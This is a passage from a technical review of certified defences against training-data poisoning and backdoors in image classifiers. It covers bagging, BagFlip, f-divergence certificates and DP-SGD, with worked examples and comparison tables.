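Poison Frogs is the fish-and-dog attack by Shafahi and colleagues, and Bullseye Polytope works in a similar way. A little noise followed by cleaning stopped both with almost no loss of accuracy. The other two attacks work on models trained from scratch, and stopping them took enough noise to lower accuracy by about 20 points. The lightest noise even raised the success of Sleeper Agent. At σ = 0.5, part of the remaining success is ordinary error. A model with 47% accuracy and its errors spread evenly over the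 other nine classes would predict the attacker's class about 6% of the time by accident.

These success rates do not test the certificates. The experiments used very few training runs instead of thousands, since Hong's group found that even one could be enough in practice. The attacks were also far larger than any radius the method could certify. One common attack budget lets each pixel value change by up to 16 brightness levels, which gives a norm of up to 3.48 for one CIFAR-10 image and, taking the root of the summed squares, up to 78 for 500 images. Even if 10,000 models trained with σ = 1.0 had all agreed, the certified radius would have been about 3.2.

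The paper also describes its guarantee as covering changes of two brightness levels. For one image, such a change has a norm of 0.43, which a certificate can cover. For 500 images, the combined norm is 9.7, three times the largest possible radius. The description therefore holds for a few altered images but not for the attacks in the experiments.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge an "extremely large gap" between what they can certify and what attacks achieve. When diffusion models clean test images, the best practical attacks come within a few percentage points of the certified accuracy. For poisoned training sets, attacks failed even at sizes where nothing could be certified. Hong and colleagues suggest that either the attacks are too weak or the certificate is loose and a more careful analysis could tighten it.

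Because the Gaussian radius is tight, improving the certificate would require information beyond the vote shares. The attacks may also be too weak, because finding the worst poison is much harder than finding the worst change to a test image. An attacker who changes a test image can follow the gradient of a finished network, whereas a poisoner has to predict how a whole training run will respond to each change.

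Hong's team say the certificate does not hold against backdoors because the attacker also changes the test image. RAB's weaker guarantee, which compares two training sets on the same triggered image, still applies to a clean-label backdoor within the radius.

To recover some of the accuracy lost to noise, Hong's group first trained a model for ten epochs on the tampered images without any noise, then continued on the cleaned ones. This raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2.2 points in some settings, but it invalidates the certificate, because the weights that start the second stage depend on the attacker's images without any noise in between. The group argues that the guarantee survives because the method places no restriction on how a model trains or where its weights start.

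The defender can avoid this problem by starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large public collection of photographs, if the attacker could not alter that collection. Using this network also helped more, raising the accuracy of models facing the Witches' Brew attack from 46.0% to 67.7% with σ = 0.5. To avoid the problem, the defender must also train the pretrained network directly on the cleaned images, but one variant in the paper first trains it for a few epochs on the tampered ones.

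## Combining noise with random subsampling

RAB's certificate does not cover changed labels or the direct effect of a trigger on the test image. Wang and colleagues covered both by adding noise to everything at once, but certified only 36% of their test digits against any two changes.

Even their 10,000 models could not have certified a prediction against three changes. The noise flipped each value with probability 0.1, so the tight bound for label flips also applies to pixels. Under that bound, certifying against three changes requires the true share of votes against the winner to be below 1 in 1,458. After the failure probability of 0.001 is divided among 1,000 test images, a unanimous vote shows only that this share is below about 1 in 720.

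### Why noise alone scales badly

This certificate is measured in changes to single pixels and labels, but an attacker who controls a training example can usually rewrite all of it, which for an MNIST digit means 784 pixels and a label. The number of fully rewritten examples the certificate covers is therefore the certified number of changes divided by 785, rounded down.

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ran this test on the 13,007 training images of ones and sevens. They flipped each value with probability 0.3 and trained 1,000 models. Certified accuracy was zero at 50 poisoned examples. At that noise level, even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models certifies fewer than ten changed values, which is too few to cover a single poisoned example.

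Gaussian noise has the same difficulty in a milder form, because RAB's limit on the change per image shrinks as 1/√*m* for *m* altered images. If an attacker changes 600 images by a length of 1.0 each, the total change is √600, or about 24.5. A unanimous vote of 1,000 models can certify robustness to that change only if σ is about 10, which is ten times the full range from black to white.

### Bagging

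Jia and colleagues left the data unchanged and used bagging to train each model on only a few examples. Leo Breiman introduced bagging in 1996 to make classifiers more accurate. It draws a bag of *k* examples at random, with replacement, from the *n* in the training set. The base learner trains one model on each bag, and the models vote.

If *m* of the *n* examples are poisoned, each draw misses the poison with probability 1 − *m*/*n*, and the whole bag is clean with probability

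(1 − *m*/*n*)^*k*.

With bags of 100 and 1% poison, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366. Most bags contain some poison, but usually only one or two examples.

The random choice of bag acts as the smoothing noise. A clean bag is equally likely under the received training set and the unpoisoned one, so it gives no evidence about which set it came from. A bag with an altered example can come from only one of the two sets. In the worst case, every model with such a bag switches from the winner to the runner-up, so the lead shrinks by twice the share of those bags. The winner is therefore safe if

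*p*A − *p*B > 2(1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)^*k*).

In the example, the right-hand side is 1.27. No lead can exceed 1, so bagging certifies nothing at 1% poison with bags of 100. More than half the bags must be clean, which limits the poison to 0.69% of the training set for bags of 100 and to 2.3% for bags of 30. Smaller bags raise the limit but give each model less training data.

Within that limit the attacker may do anything to the poisoned examples, including rewriting every pixel and the label. Jia and colleagues proved that the bound is tight for a defender who knows only the vote shares. They also derived limits for attackers who delete or add examples. With Δ for the lead *p*A − *p*B, the number of examples has to stay below the following values:

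| Attack | Limit | *n* = 60,000, *k* = 100, Δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Change examples | *n*(1 − (1 − Δ/2)^(1/*k*)) | 357 |
| Add examples | *n*((1 + Δ)^(1/*k*) − 1) | 386 |
| Delete examples | *n*(1 − (1 − Δ)^(1/*k*)) | 1,365 |

Deletion does the least damage because it only removes bags from the vote. The winner can lose the votes of bags that contained a deleted example, but the runner-up gains none because no new bags replace them.

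On the full MNIST dataset, 1,000 networks trained on bags of 100 examples reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% against 100 poisoned examples, at least one of which would appear in about 15% of the bags. On ones and sevens, bags of 50 gave 96.95% against 50 poisoned examples, whereas adding noise to every pixel and label had given zero. For CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues found that features from a pretrained image network improved certified accuracy considerably, provided nobody had poisoned the pretraining data.

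In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) used a binary integer linear program to compute a collective certificate for bagging, which is the maximum number of predictions that one poisoned training set could change at once.

### Noise on top of bagging: BagFlip

The bagging bound gives no guarantee for a bag that contains a poisoned example, even if the attacker changed only one pixel of that example. If the attacker can make only small changes, noise on the sampled examples may hide them. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines bagging with this kind of noise. It draws a bag with replacement, then keeps each feature, such as a pixel, with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a different value chosen at random. It can also randomise the labels and the test input in the same way.

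The certificate limits both the number of altered training examples and the number of values changed in each. To compute it, Zhang and colleagues grouped the possible noisy bags by how many altered examples each bag contains and how much better its noisy values match one dataset than the other. All bags in a group have the same likelihood ratio, so the worst function can again take the groups in order of that ratio.

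The calculation is slow because the number of groups grows with the size of the bag and the number of features. For MNIST, computing the thresholds took 85 hours on one processor core, while plain bagging needs 16 seconds. Skipping the calculation for bags with many altered examples and counting them as lost cut the time to two hours and keeps the certificate valid. With bags of 150 and 0.5% poison, only about 1 bag in 80,000 contains more than six altered examples.

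The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST when the attacker may change one pixel in each altered training image and leaves the labels and test images alone:

| Altered training images | 0% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging, bags of 100 | 94.5% | 66.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bagging, bags of 80 | 93.6% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BagFlip, 90% of pixels kept | 93.6% | 76.0% | 27.7% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
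| BagFlip, 80% of pixels kept | 90.7% | 73.9% | 46.2% | 33.4% | 24.2% | 5.1% |

Both BagFlip rows use bags of 100. The second row is the fairest comparison with the third, because Zhang and colleagues chose bags of 80 to match BagFlip's accuracy without poison. The noise still gives a clear gain in that comparison, but the gain depends on the attacker changing very few pixels. When the attacker could change eight or more pixels in each altered image, plain bagging did better than the noisier version of BagFlip.

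BagFlip also certifies predictions when the attacker adds a trigger to the test image. On zeros and ones from MNIST, it reached 91.9% certified accuracy against an attacker who changes one pixel in each of 3% of the training images and one pixel in the test image. RAB's certified accuracy was zero at 1.5%. On airplanes and birds from CIFAR-10, with 0.2% of the training images poisoned, BagFlip's certified accuracy was 29% and RAB's was zero, but a classifier that always gives the same answer would reach 50%. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset and on EMBER, a malware dataset, BagFlip's certified radius against backdoors was almost zero.

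BagFlip also requires features with a fixed list of possible values, and it measures an attack by how many features change, not by how much they change. An attacker who brightens a whole photograph imperceptibly has changed every pixel, so the noise on the pixels adds no protection. Rose and Oprea point out that BagFlip treats the label as one more feature. Labels and features therefore need the same noise and the same number of possible values. This rules out label noise for black-and-white images of digits, because each pixel has two possible values and the label has ten.

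### A four-part attack budget

Rose and Oprea's framework removes these restrictions. They describe the attacker by four separate limits:

- the number *m* of training examples that the attacker alters,
- the largest distance ε that the features of an altered example may move,
- whether the labels of those examples may change,
- the largest distance that the test input may move.

The distance can be any standard measure, such as Euclidean length or the largest change to a single pixel. Earlier threat models are special cases. For example, bagging puts no limit on the second item, and a pure label-flipping attack sets it to zero. The attacker can replace training examples but cannot add or delete them.

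The defender draws a bag, adds noise to the features of each sampled example, and trains a model. The noise can be Gaussian, uniform, Laplace or random flipping, and the labels can have their own noise. If the attack budget includes a trigger on the test image, the defender adds noise to that image too.

If the attacker can change labels, adding noise only to the images is no improvement over bagging alone. A changed label in the bag would reveal which dataset the bag came from, no matter how well the noise hid the changed pixels.

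### Measuring distance with f-divergences

RAB and BagFlip each needed a new derivation of the worst-case function. Rose and Oprea avoid this by using f-divergences, an approach Dvijotham and colleagues developed for test inputs in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (2020).

Let *P* be the distribution of noisy data from the received dataset, and *Q* the distribution from the attacked one. For each possible outcome, let *u* be its probability under *Q* divided by its probability under *P*. An f-divergence is the average of *f*(*u*) under *P*, where *f* is a convex function with *f*(1) = 0. If *P* and *Q* are identical, *u* is always 1 and the divergence is zero. Choosing *f*(*u*) = *u* ln *u* gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Choosing *f*(*u*) = ½|*u* − 1| gives the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between an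 event's probability under *P* and its probability under *Q*, so no vote share can change by more than this distance.

A single average loses information about the likelihood ratios, which is why the Kullback–Leibler certificate for label flips was so loose. The hockey-stick divergence avoids the loss by using a whole family of functions, one for each multiplier *c*. For *c* ≥ 1, it is the largest value of

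*Q*(*S*) − *cP*(*S*)

over all sets *S* of possible outcomes. Call this value *H*(*c*). The name comes from the graph of the function *f*, which is flat up to *u* = *c* and then rises in a straight line. With *c* = 1, it is the total variation distance.

To use it, let *S* be all the noisy datasets on which the base learner votes against the winning class. With a winning share of *p*, the definition says that the share of votes against the winner under attack is at most

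*c*(1 − *p*) + *H*(*c*).

With two classes, the winner is safe if this bound is below one half for at least one *c*. Each *c* gives a valid bound, so the defender can use the smallest.

In the example of training label 17, the noise flips each label with probability 0.1, and the attacker changes one label. The winner's vote share is 0.95. With *c* = 1, *H* is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the bound on the share of votes against the winner is 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85, which is useless. With *c* = 9, *H* is 0.9 − 9 × 0.1 = 0, and the bound is 9 × 0.05 = 0.45. The winner then keeps at least 0.55 of the votes, which is the worst case found earlier. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that using the exact hockey-stick divergences at all multipliers always gives the tight certificate. Privacy researchers call the divergence as a function of the multiplier a privacy profile.

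### Grouping the bags

The distribution of noisy bags mixes all *n*^*k* ways to draw a bag, about 10⁴⁷⁸ for bags of 100 from 60,000 images, so computing *H* exactly seems infeasible at first.

Rose and Oprea pair each bag from the received dataset with the bag from the attacked dataset that contains the same example numbers. Because f-divergences are convex, the divergence between the two mixtures is at most the average divergence between the paired bags. For a given type of noise and attack budget, the largest possible divergence within a pair depends only on the number *s* of altered examples in the bag. The 10⁴⁷⁸ pairs therefore fall into *k* + 1 groups, and the binomial distribution gives the share of pairs in each group.

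Take Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and let the attacker move each altered example by a Euclidean length of at most ε. A bag with *s* altered examples moves by at most ε√*s* in total. The total variation distance between the two noisy versions of this bag is 2Φ(ε√*s*/2σ) − 1. With bags of 100, 1% poison, ε = 1 and σ = 0.5, the sum is:

| Altered examples in the bag | Share of bags | Distance between paired bags | Product |
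|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.366 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.370 | 0.683 | 0.252 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.843 | 0.156 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 0.917 | 0.056 |
| 4 or more | 0.018 | 0.959 | 0.018 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.482 |

The attacker can therefore change any class's vote share by at most 0.482. With bagging alone, every distance after the first row would be 1, and the total would be 0.634. Adding noise brings the total below one half, which makes a certificate possible. With two classes, the winning class needs a vote share above 0.982 for a certificate.

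Other multipliers can lower the required vote share. At *c* = 2.5, the same sum with hockey-stick divergences gives about 0.405, and the required share falls to 0.962, so the defender can tolerate 3.8% of the votes going against the winner instead of 1.8%. For bagging alone, *H*(*c*) stays at 0.634 for every *c* ≥ 1, so changing the multiplier cannot help.

The averaging step can make the certificate looser than necessary because it in effect gives the observer in the hypothesis test a list of which examples are in the bag. With plain bagging, the observer could usually work out this list from the bag itself, so the certificate is no looser, and Rose and Oprea recover the bound of Jia and colleagues exactly. With noisy examples, the list is extra information that the base learner never receives, so the smoothed classifier may be more robust than the certificate indicates. BagFlip's certificates,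 which the framework also reproduces, may be loose for the same reason.

### Results for altered training images

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST experiment and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 experiment, using either the full dataset or just two classes (ones and sevens for MNIST, airplanes and birds for CIFAR-10). In the first set of experiments, the attacker could change training images but not labels or test images. MNIST models used bags of 100 and σ = 0.5, and CIFAR-10 models used bags of 1,000 and σ = 0.35.

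Plain bagging was always the most accurate without poison. Adding noise allowed certificates at higher poisoning rates, and Gaussian noise was generally the best choice. Uniform noise was competitive only when the budget limited the sum of the pixel changes and the attacker altered less than about 1.2% of the images. Under that kind of budget, Laplace noise was slightly better than Gaussian noise once the attacker altered 1.5% or more.

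The advantage over bagging shrank quickly as the allowed change grew. On MNIST, the certificates were much larger than those of plain bagging at ε = 1 but nearly the same at ε = 2. This is because, by the sum above, the attacker can move at most 0.29 of the votes at ε = 0.5, 0.48 at ε = 1, and 0.62 at ε = 2, which is close to the 0.63 for unlimited changes. Raising σ along with ε would restore the protection, but the images would eventually become too noisy to classify. Rose and Oprea recommend plain bagging when the attacker can make large changes.

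A defender can make the bags smaller instead of adding noise. With bags of 50 and no noise, 1% poison can move at most 0.395 of the votes, so a vote share of 0.895 is enough for a certificate. This is lower than the 0.962 required with bags of 100 and noise, and the certificate covers changes of any size. However, models trained on 50 clean images may agree less often than models trained on 100 noisy ones, and only an experiment can show whether this outweighs the lower threshold.

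Rose and Oprea compared methods at the same bag size, so their results do not show how much of the gain a smaller bag would have achieved. They acknowledge that they do not understand the trade-off between subsampling and noise well. In BagFlip's experiments, reducing the bag size from 100 to 80 achieved about half the gain from light noise at 0.5% poisoning, but none of it at 1%.

### Results for labels and triggers

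In the second set of experiments, attackers could change both the image and the label of each poisoned example. Label noise helped only on the two-class tasks. For distinguishing ones from sevens, strong noise on images and labels, with bags of 30 examples, gave certificates with up to 3.5% of the training set poisoned. Plain bagging with bags of the same size cannot give certificates beyond 2.3%, although bags of 15 would raise that limit to 4.5%.

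For backdoors, the attacker could not change labels but could change the test image by as much as each poisoned training image. Unlike RAB's guarantee, this one also covers the trigger's direct effect on the trained model. The possible shift is larger because the trigger changes the test image even for a model trained on a clean bag. In the worked example, a trigger of length 1 on the test image raises the shift from 0.48 to 0.81, and doubling σ to 1.0 brings it back to about 0.50. Rose and Oprea accordingly used more noise for backdoors, with σ at 0.75 and 1.0 on MNIST. They also used larger bags, of 300 for the ten-digit task and 100 for ones and sevens.

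They re-tested RAB on the same attacks by training its models on the full noisy dataset and converting the attack budget into a total change. On ones and sevens, RAB's certified accuracy was trivial at poisoning rates above 0.5%, while the new method still certified more than 45% of test images at a rate of 2%.

RAB's failure follows from its formula. With σ = 1.0, a unanimous vote of 10,000 models gives a total radius of about 3.2, enough to cover roughly ten training images each changed by a distance of 1. Poisoning 0.5% of the training set changes 65 images by that much. A bag of 100 images contains on average only 0.5 altered images at that rate, and 2 at a 2% rate, so the same noise has to mask far fewer changes.

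The 45% at 2% poison is still weak for a two-class task, since always answering "one" would score slightly more than half.

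## Noise inside the optimiser

A defender can also train on the whole dataset, without adding noise to it, and put the randomness into the training procedure, as DP-SGD does. DP-SGD adds noise to protect privacy. Training should be almost equally likely to produce a given model whether or not any one person's record was in the training set. This property also limits poisoning. If changing a few examples barely affects the probabilities of the possible trained models, it also barely affects their vote. The certificate here comes from the optimiser's own noise, unlike in RAB's test of DP-SGD.

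### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

A training algorithm *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example and any set *S* of possible models,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. To apply the definition to poisoning, let *S* be all the models that would put a given test input in class B. Its probability is then B's vote share. If δ = 0, one changed example can multiply that share by at most e^ε, and *k* changed examples by at most e^(*k*ε). With two classes and a winning share of *p*, the winner is safe if

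e^(*k*ε)(1 − *p*) < ½.

Randomized response, the label noise described earlier, is differentially private for the labels. If each label is flipped with probability *q*, a given noisy label is at most (1 − *q*)/*q* times as likely under one true label as under the other, so ε = ln((1 − *q*)/*q*), or about 2.2 at *q* = 0.1. Substituting this into the condition gives *p* > 1 − ½(*q*/(1 − *q*))^*k*, which equals the tight bound when *k* is small. For many flips, the privacy bound is looser because it counts every noisy label as the strongest possible evidence of the attack. At *q* = 0.4, a vote share of 0.9 certifies only three flips under the privacy bound but at least ten under the tight bound.

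In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) studied an attacker who wants to minimise some quantity, such as the distance between the trained model and a model of the attacker's choice. They proved that if the quantity is never negative and δ = 0, changing *k* examples cannot reduce its expected value below e^(−*k*ε) times the original. With ε = 0.1, halving the expected value takes at least seven changed examples. If δ is positive, the lower bound is weaker and reaches zero after a finite number of changes.

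Ma and colleagues also attacked two kinds of private learner, using gradient descent to design the poisoned data. The attacks worked when they could alter enough examples, but did less damage than the bound allows. As with the clean-label attacks on denoised images, either better attacks exist or the bound is loose.

### DP-SGD as a smoothing mechanism

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the weights should move to reduce the error, and takes a small step. DP-SGD changes the procedure as follows:

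1. Put each training example into the minibatch independently with probability γ.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the minibatch, and shorten any gradient whose Euclidean length exceeds a limit *C*.
3. Add up the gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Update the weights with the noisy sum and repeat.

The clipping in step 2 lets the certificate cover arbitrary examples. An inserted image can have any pixels and any label, but it moves the sum by at most *C*, and only in the steps that sample it. The same limit applies to removing an example. Replacing an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. The defender should fix γ and the number of steps in advance, because additions and removals alter the size of the dataset.

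Each step reveals a little about whether the attacker altered the data, and this evidence accumulates. Suppose the attacker adds *R* examples. A minibatch contains *R*γ of them on average, so they shift the sum by up to *R*γ*C* on average, against noise of σ*C*. Saxena and colleagues observe that when σ/γ is large, a step behaves much like plain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ/γ. Independent Gaussian shifts combine as the square root of their summed squares, so *T* steps give √*T* times the evidence of one. The winner therefore keeps a vote share of at least about

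Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *R*γ√*T*/σ),

and with two classes the prediction is safe when

*R* < σΦ⁻¹(*p*)/(γ√*T*).

This is the formula of Cohen and colleagues with a number of training examples in place of the length of a shift.

For CIFAR-10, Saxena's group used σ = 3 and an average minibatch of 128 out of 50,000 images, so γ = 0.00256. Eight epochs, or passes through the data, take 3,125 steps. If an attacker adds 40 images, roughly one minibatch in ten contains one of them. The shift per step is 40 × 0.00256/3, or 0.034 in units of the noise, and over 3,125 steps it grows to 1.91. A class with 99% of the votes starts at Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 and falls to 0.42, a share of 66%, so the prediction is safe.

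The limit in this example is 48 images added or removed (about 0.1% of the training set), or 24 replaced. An exact calculation would give a slightly lower limit, because the number of altered images varies between minibatches.

### The first pointwise certificates and a gap in their proof

In *Enhancing the Antidote*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) were the first to use differential privacy to certify individual predictions. They trained many models with DP-SGD, counted the models' votes, and searched for the largest number of changes to the training data at which the winning class's worst-case share still exceeded the runner-up's.

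They tracked the accumulated evidence with Rényi differential privacy, which measures the difference between two distributions by averaging a power of their likelihood ratio. For a chosen order *a* > 1, the Rényi divergence is

D*ₐ*(*P*‖*Q*) = (1/(*a* − 1)) ln E*Q*[(*P*/*Q*)^*a*],

where E*Q* is the average under *Q*. Privacy budgets measured this way simply add up over training steps. If the total is at most ε, a vote share of *x* can rise to at most (e^ε*x*)^((*a* − 1)/*a*), and the defender can choose the order that gives the best bound.

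Extending a guarantee from one altered example to many is harder. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) certifies models that many users train jointly. Its generic conversion triples the privacy budget and halves the order for each additional malicious user. The order must stay above 1, so the conversion can cover only a few malicious users. In *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2024) found that analysing the random sampling directly instead could cut the noise required for groups of records by a factor of more than ten.

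Liu and colleagues treated *r* altered examples as a single example that enters the minibatch with probability 1 − (1 − γ)^*r*, the chance that at least one of the *r* is sampled. They trained 1,000 networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and reported a certified accuracy of 52.21% against 80 added or removed examples, compared with 27.23% for the best earlier method they tested. The median certified radius was 56% larger than that of bagging tuned to the same accuracy without an attack, and the maximum was 130% larger.

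Counting the models' votes gave larger radii than averaging their probability scores for moderately confident predictions, because a vote discards each model's own uncertainty. Averaging gave larger radii for the most confident predictions.

Saxena and colleagues found a mistake in how the 2023 proof extends from one altered example to several. The proof relies on a theorem that requires all the altered examples together to move the gradient sum by at most *C*, but clipping only guarantees this for each example separately. Three altered examples in the same minibatch can move the sum by 3*C*.

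The error is obvious in a short training run. As *r* grows, 1 − (1 − γ)^*r* approaches 1, so the 2023 formula gives the same result for an unlimited number of altered examples as for one example that is in every minibatch. With σ = 3, ten training steps and a vote of 99% to 1%, it would certify the prediction against any number of added examples. That guarantee cannot be true, because an attacker who adds enough examples can overwhelm the noise in every step.

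Saxena's group proved a corrected version in which the noise level is σ/*r* instead of σ. This is valid but very pessimistic, because it assumes that whenever one altered example enters a minibatch, all *r* of them do. In the CIFAR-10 example with eight epochs and 99% of the votes, a rough calculation gives these limits:

| Method of accounting | Added or removed images |
|---|---|
| 2023 formula | about 30 |
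| Corrected Rényi formula | about 4 |
| Gaussian approximation | about 48 |

The flawed formula gives a smaller number than the Gaussian approximation. Two altered images rarely share a minibatch at this sampling rate, so ignoring the overlap causes little error, and the looseness of the Rényi bound more than offsets it. The radii that Liu and colleagues published may therefore be correct even though their proof does not establish them. Recalculating the radii with exact accounting would show whether they are. Later in 2026, Rose and Oprea credited the 2023 paper with improving the group privacy analysis and did not mention the correction in their review of related work.

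### Privacy profiles

A single pair (ε, δ) describes DP-SGD poorly, because the same training run satisfies differential privacy for many pairs, with a larger ε allowing a smaller δ. The privacy profile δ(ε) is the smallest valid δ for each ε, and it equals the hockey-stick divergence with multiplier e^ε.

Each point on the profile gives a bound on the vote. If class A has a share of at least *p*A before the attack, then rearranging the definition shows that it keeps at least e^(−ε)(*p*A − δ(ε)) afterwards. The votes for classes other than B obey the same bound, starting from 1 − *p*B. The defender can choose the best ε for each, including negative values, so the prediction is safe if

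max e^(−ε)(*p*A − δ(ε)) + max e^(−ε)(1 − *p*B − δ(ε)) > 1,

where each maximum runs over all ε. This is the condition Saxena and colleagues prove, and it is RAB's condition on β\* written in the language of privacy.

The advantage of profiles is that software can compute them for thousands of steps. For each possible outcome of a step, the privacy loss is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio under the two datasets. Losses from successive steps add up, so the program combines their distributions numerically and computes the profile from the result. Saxena's group used Google's open-source privacy library for this. The Rényi method also adds up losses, but it keeps only one average of the distribution for each order. For plain Gaussian noise and a vote of 99% to 1%, the 2023 condition allows a total shift of only 1.45 standard deviations, while the exact limit is 2.33.

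### Separating additions from removals

An attacker with a budget of *R* changes can split it into additions and removals in *R* + 1 ways, and each split has its own profile. The defender can compute a certificate for each split and keep the weakest. This is better than computing a single certificate from the largest δ(ε) over all the splits, which would combine the worst features of attacks that cannot happen together.

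A simplified case shows the difference. Suppose a two-class task where training uses one minibatch and almost no noise, and the winning class has 68% of the votes. The attacker either adds or removes a group of examples that has a 20% chance of being represented in the minibatch.

- If the attacker adds the group, 80% of the models are unaffected and the others may all vote against the winner. The winner keeps at least 0.8 × 0.68, or 54.4%.
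- If the attacker removes the group, the models that used it disappear. In the worst case they had all voted for the winner, which leaves (0.68 − 0.20)/0.80, or 60%.
- If the defender merges the two profiles before computing the certificate, the guaranteed share is only 48%.

Neither attack changes the prediction, but the merged calculation does not certify it. For the same reason, bagging has separate limits for additions and deletions.

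Saxena and colleagues illustrate the gain with 100 changes and σ = 0.05, far less noise than the σ = 3 in their experiments. At σ = 3 the gain is probably small, because only the total number of changes matters in the Gaussian approximation. The separate calculation also makes the certificate tight for a defender who treats the learner as a black box. Even so, the certificate allows for an observer who sees the noisy gradient at every step, although the vote depends only on the finished models.

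### Comparison with partition voting

Saxena's group compared DP-SGD with the general version of Levine and Feizi's partition voting, which assigns each whole training example to one model. They used 100 partitions for CIFAR-10 and 100, 150 or 200 for MNIST. All models started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, so the guarantees hold only if the attacker could not alter ImageNet.

For DP-SGD, they kept the batch-normalisation layers frozen. These layers normally rescale each image using averages over the minibatch, so one altered image could change the gradients of all the others, and clipping would not limit the total effect. Freezing them also gave much better accuracy than the usual replacement, group normalisation. They used 50 randomly transformed versions of each image to improve accuracy further.

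On both datasets, exact accounting gave higher certified accuracy than the Rényi method. Certified accuracy fell as training went from 8 epochs to 15, because every extra step adds evidence about the altered examples. In the Gaussian approximation, the radius shrinks with the square root of the number of epochs. With the paper's settings and two classes, the formula gives these limits on added or removed images:

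| Epochs | CIFAR-10, *p* = 0.90 | CIFAR-10, *p* = 0.99 | MNIST, *p* = 0.90 | MNIST, *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 26 | 48 | 29 | 53 |
| 10 | 24 | 43 | 26 | 47 |
| 12 | 21 | 39 | 24 | 43 |
| 15 | 19 | 35 | 21 | 39 |

Longer training increases the radius only if it makes the models agree much more often. On CIFAR-10, going from 8 epochs to 15 would have to raise a vote share of 0.90 to about 0.96 just to keep the same radius.

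Partition voting with 100 models certifies 39 changes when 90 models agree and 48 when 99 do. This is better than eight epochs of DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at 90% agreement and roughly equal at 99%. But 100 partitions can never certify 50 changes, whereas a unanimous vote of 10,000 privately trained models would certify about 67. With 100 partitions, each CIFAR-10 model is trained on 500 images, while a DP-SGD model is trained on all 50,000 with noisy gradients. Which method certifies more predictions depends largely on whether small training sets or noisy gradients reduce agreement between models more.

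Bagging certifies robustness to about as many added images as DP-SGD does if the bags are large. With bags of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 95% of the votes, bagging certifies robustness to 32 added images, compared with about 34 for eight epochs of DP-SGD.

### Adding a trigger to the test image

Because privacy losses add up, the defender can also extend the guarantee to cover a trigger on the test image by adding Gaussian noise to that image. The noise counts as one more step in the calculation. A trigger whose length equals the standard deviation of this noise uses up a shift of 1. In the CIFAR-10 example with 99% of the votes, this lowers the limit on altered training images from 48 to 44. A trigger twice as long lowers it to 24. The models must still reach a 99% vote on the noisy test image, which is harder than on a clean one.

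Saxena and colleagues derived a similar rule for partition voting. If an attacker alters *R* training examples, a defender who picks one of *N* partitions at random has at most an *R*/*N* chance of picking an altered one. The proof counts those cases as lost votes and applies the bound for test noise to the rest. With 100 partitions, 20 altered examples, a trigger whose length equals the noise level, and 99% of the votes initially, the winning class keeps at least 71% of the votes. For eight epochs of DP-SGD, the corresponding figure is about 83%.

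The group also considered attackers who can change each of *R* training images only slightly. The defender adds noise to the training images as well as the gradients, and the theorem multiplies the privacy profile by the total variation distance between a noisy image before and after the change. This factor is 0.38 when the length of the change equals the noise's standard deviation. The factor does not depend on how many images the attacker changes, which looks like a mistake. Each altered image makes the original and altered training sets easier to tell apart, as in RAB, so the factor should grow with the number of altered images. The theorem appears to hold only if the limit on the attacker's changes applies to their combined length, but the MNIST experiment applies it to each image separately.

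## The cost of training many models

Smoothing a dataset takes far more computation than smoothing a test input, because each vote requires training a model instead of running a trained one once.

### What the votes can share

The defender trains the models only once per dataset, because the same models can vote on every test input. Classifying a new image with 1,000 models then takes 1,000 forward passes, a hundredth of the 100,000 that Cohen and colleagues used to certify each image.

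The training runs are also independent of one another, so they can run in parallel. The 10,000 CIFAR-10 runs by Hong's group, which took 1.7 days on one GPU, would take 25 minutes on 100 GPUs, although the total computation is the same. Rose and Oprea trained many networks in parallel on bags of images. Their software could not handle the running averages of batch normalisation, so they used group normalisation instead.

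Every prediction still uses every model, so the defender has to store them all. For ImageNette, Weber and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18 models with about 11 million weights each, so the smoothed classifier has roughly 2.2 billion weights. If the training set changes, the defender has to train all the models again.

### The ceiling set by a finite vote

A class with vote share *p* wins all *N* votes with probability *p*^*N*. Setting this probability equal to α gives the Clopper–Pearson bound for a unanimous vote, which is the highest share the defender can prove:

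α^(1/*N*) ≈ 1 − ln(1/α)/*N*.

With α = 0.001, the share of votes against the winner could still be as high as about 6.9/*N*. This limits the certificate no matter how robust the base learner is. The table shows the best possible results with two classes when every model agrees. The label column uses the tight bound, and the bagging column counts replaced examples for bags of 100 drawn from 60,000.

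| Models | Provable vote share | Label flips, *q* = 0.1 | Gaussian total radius, σ = 0.5 | Bagging, replaced examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0 | 0.75 | 339 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1 | 1.23 | 406 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 2 | 1.60 | 413 |
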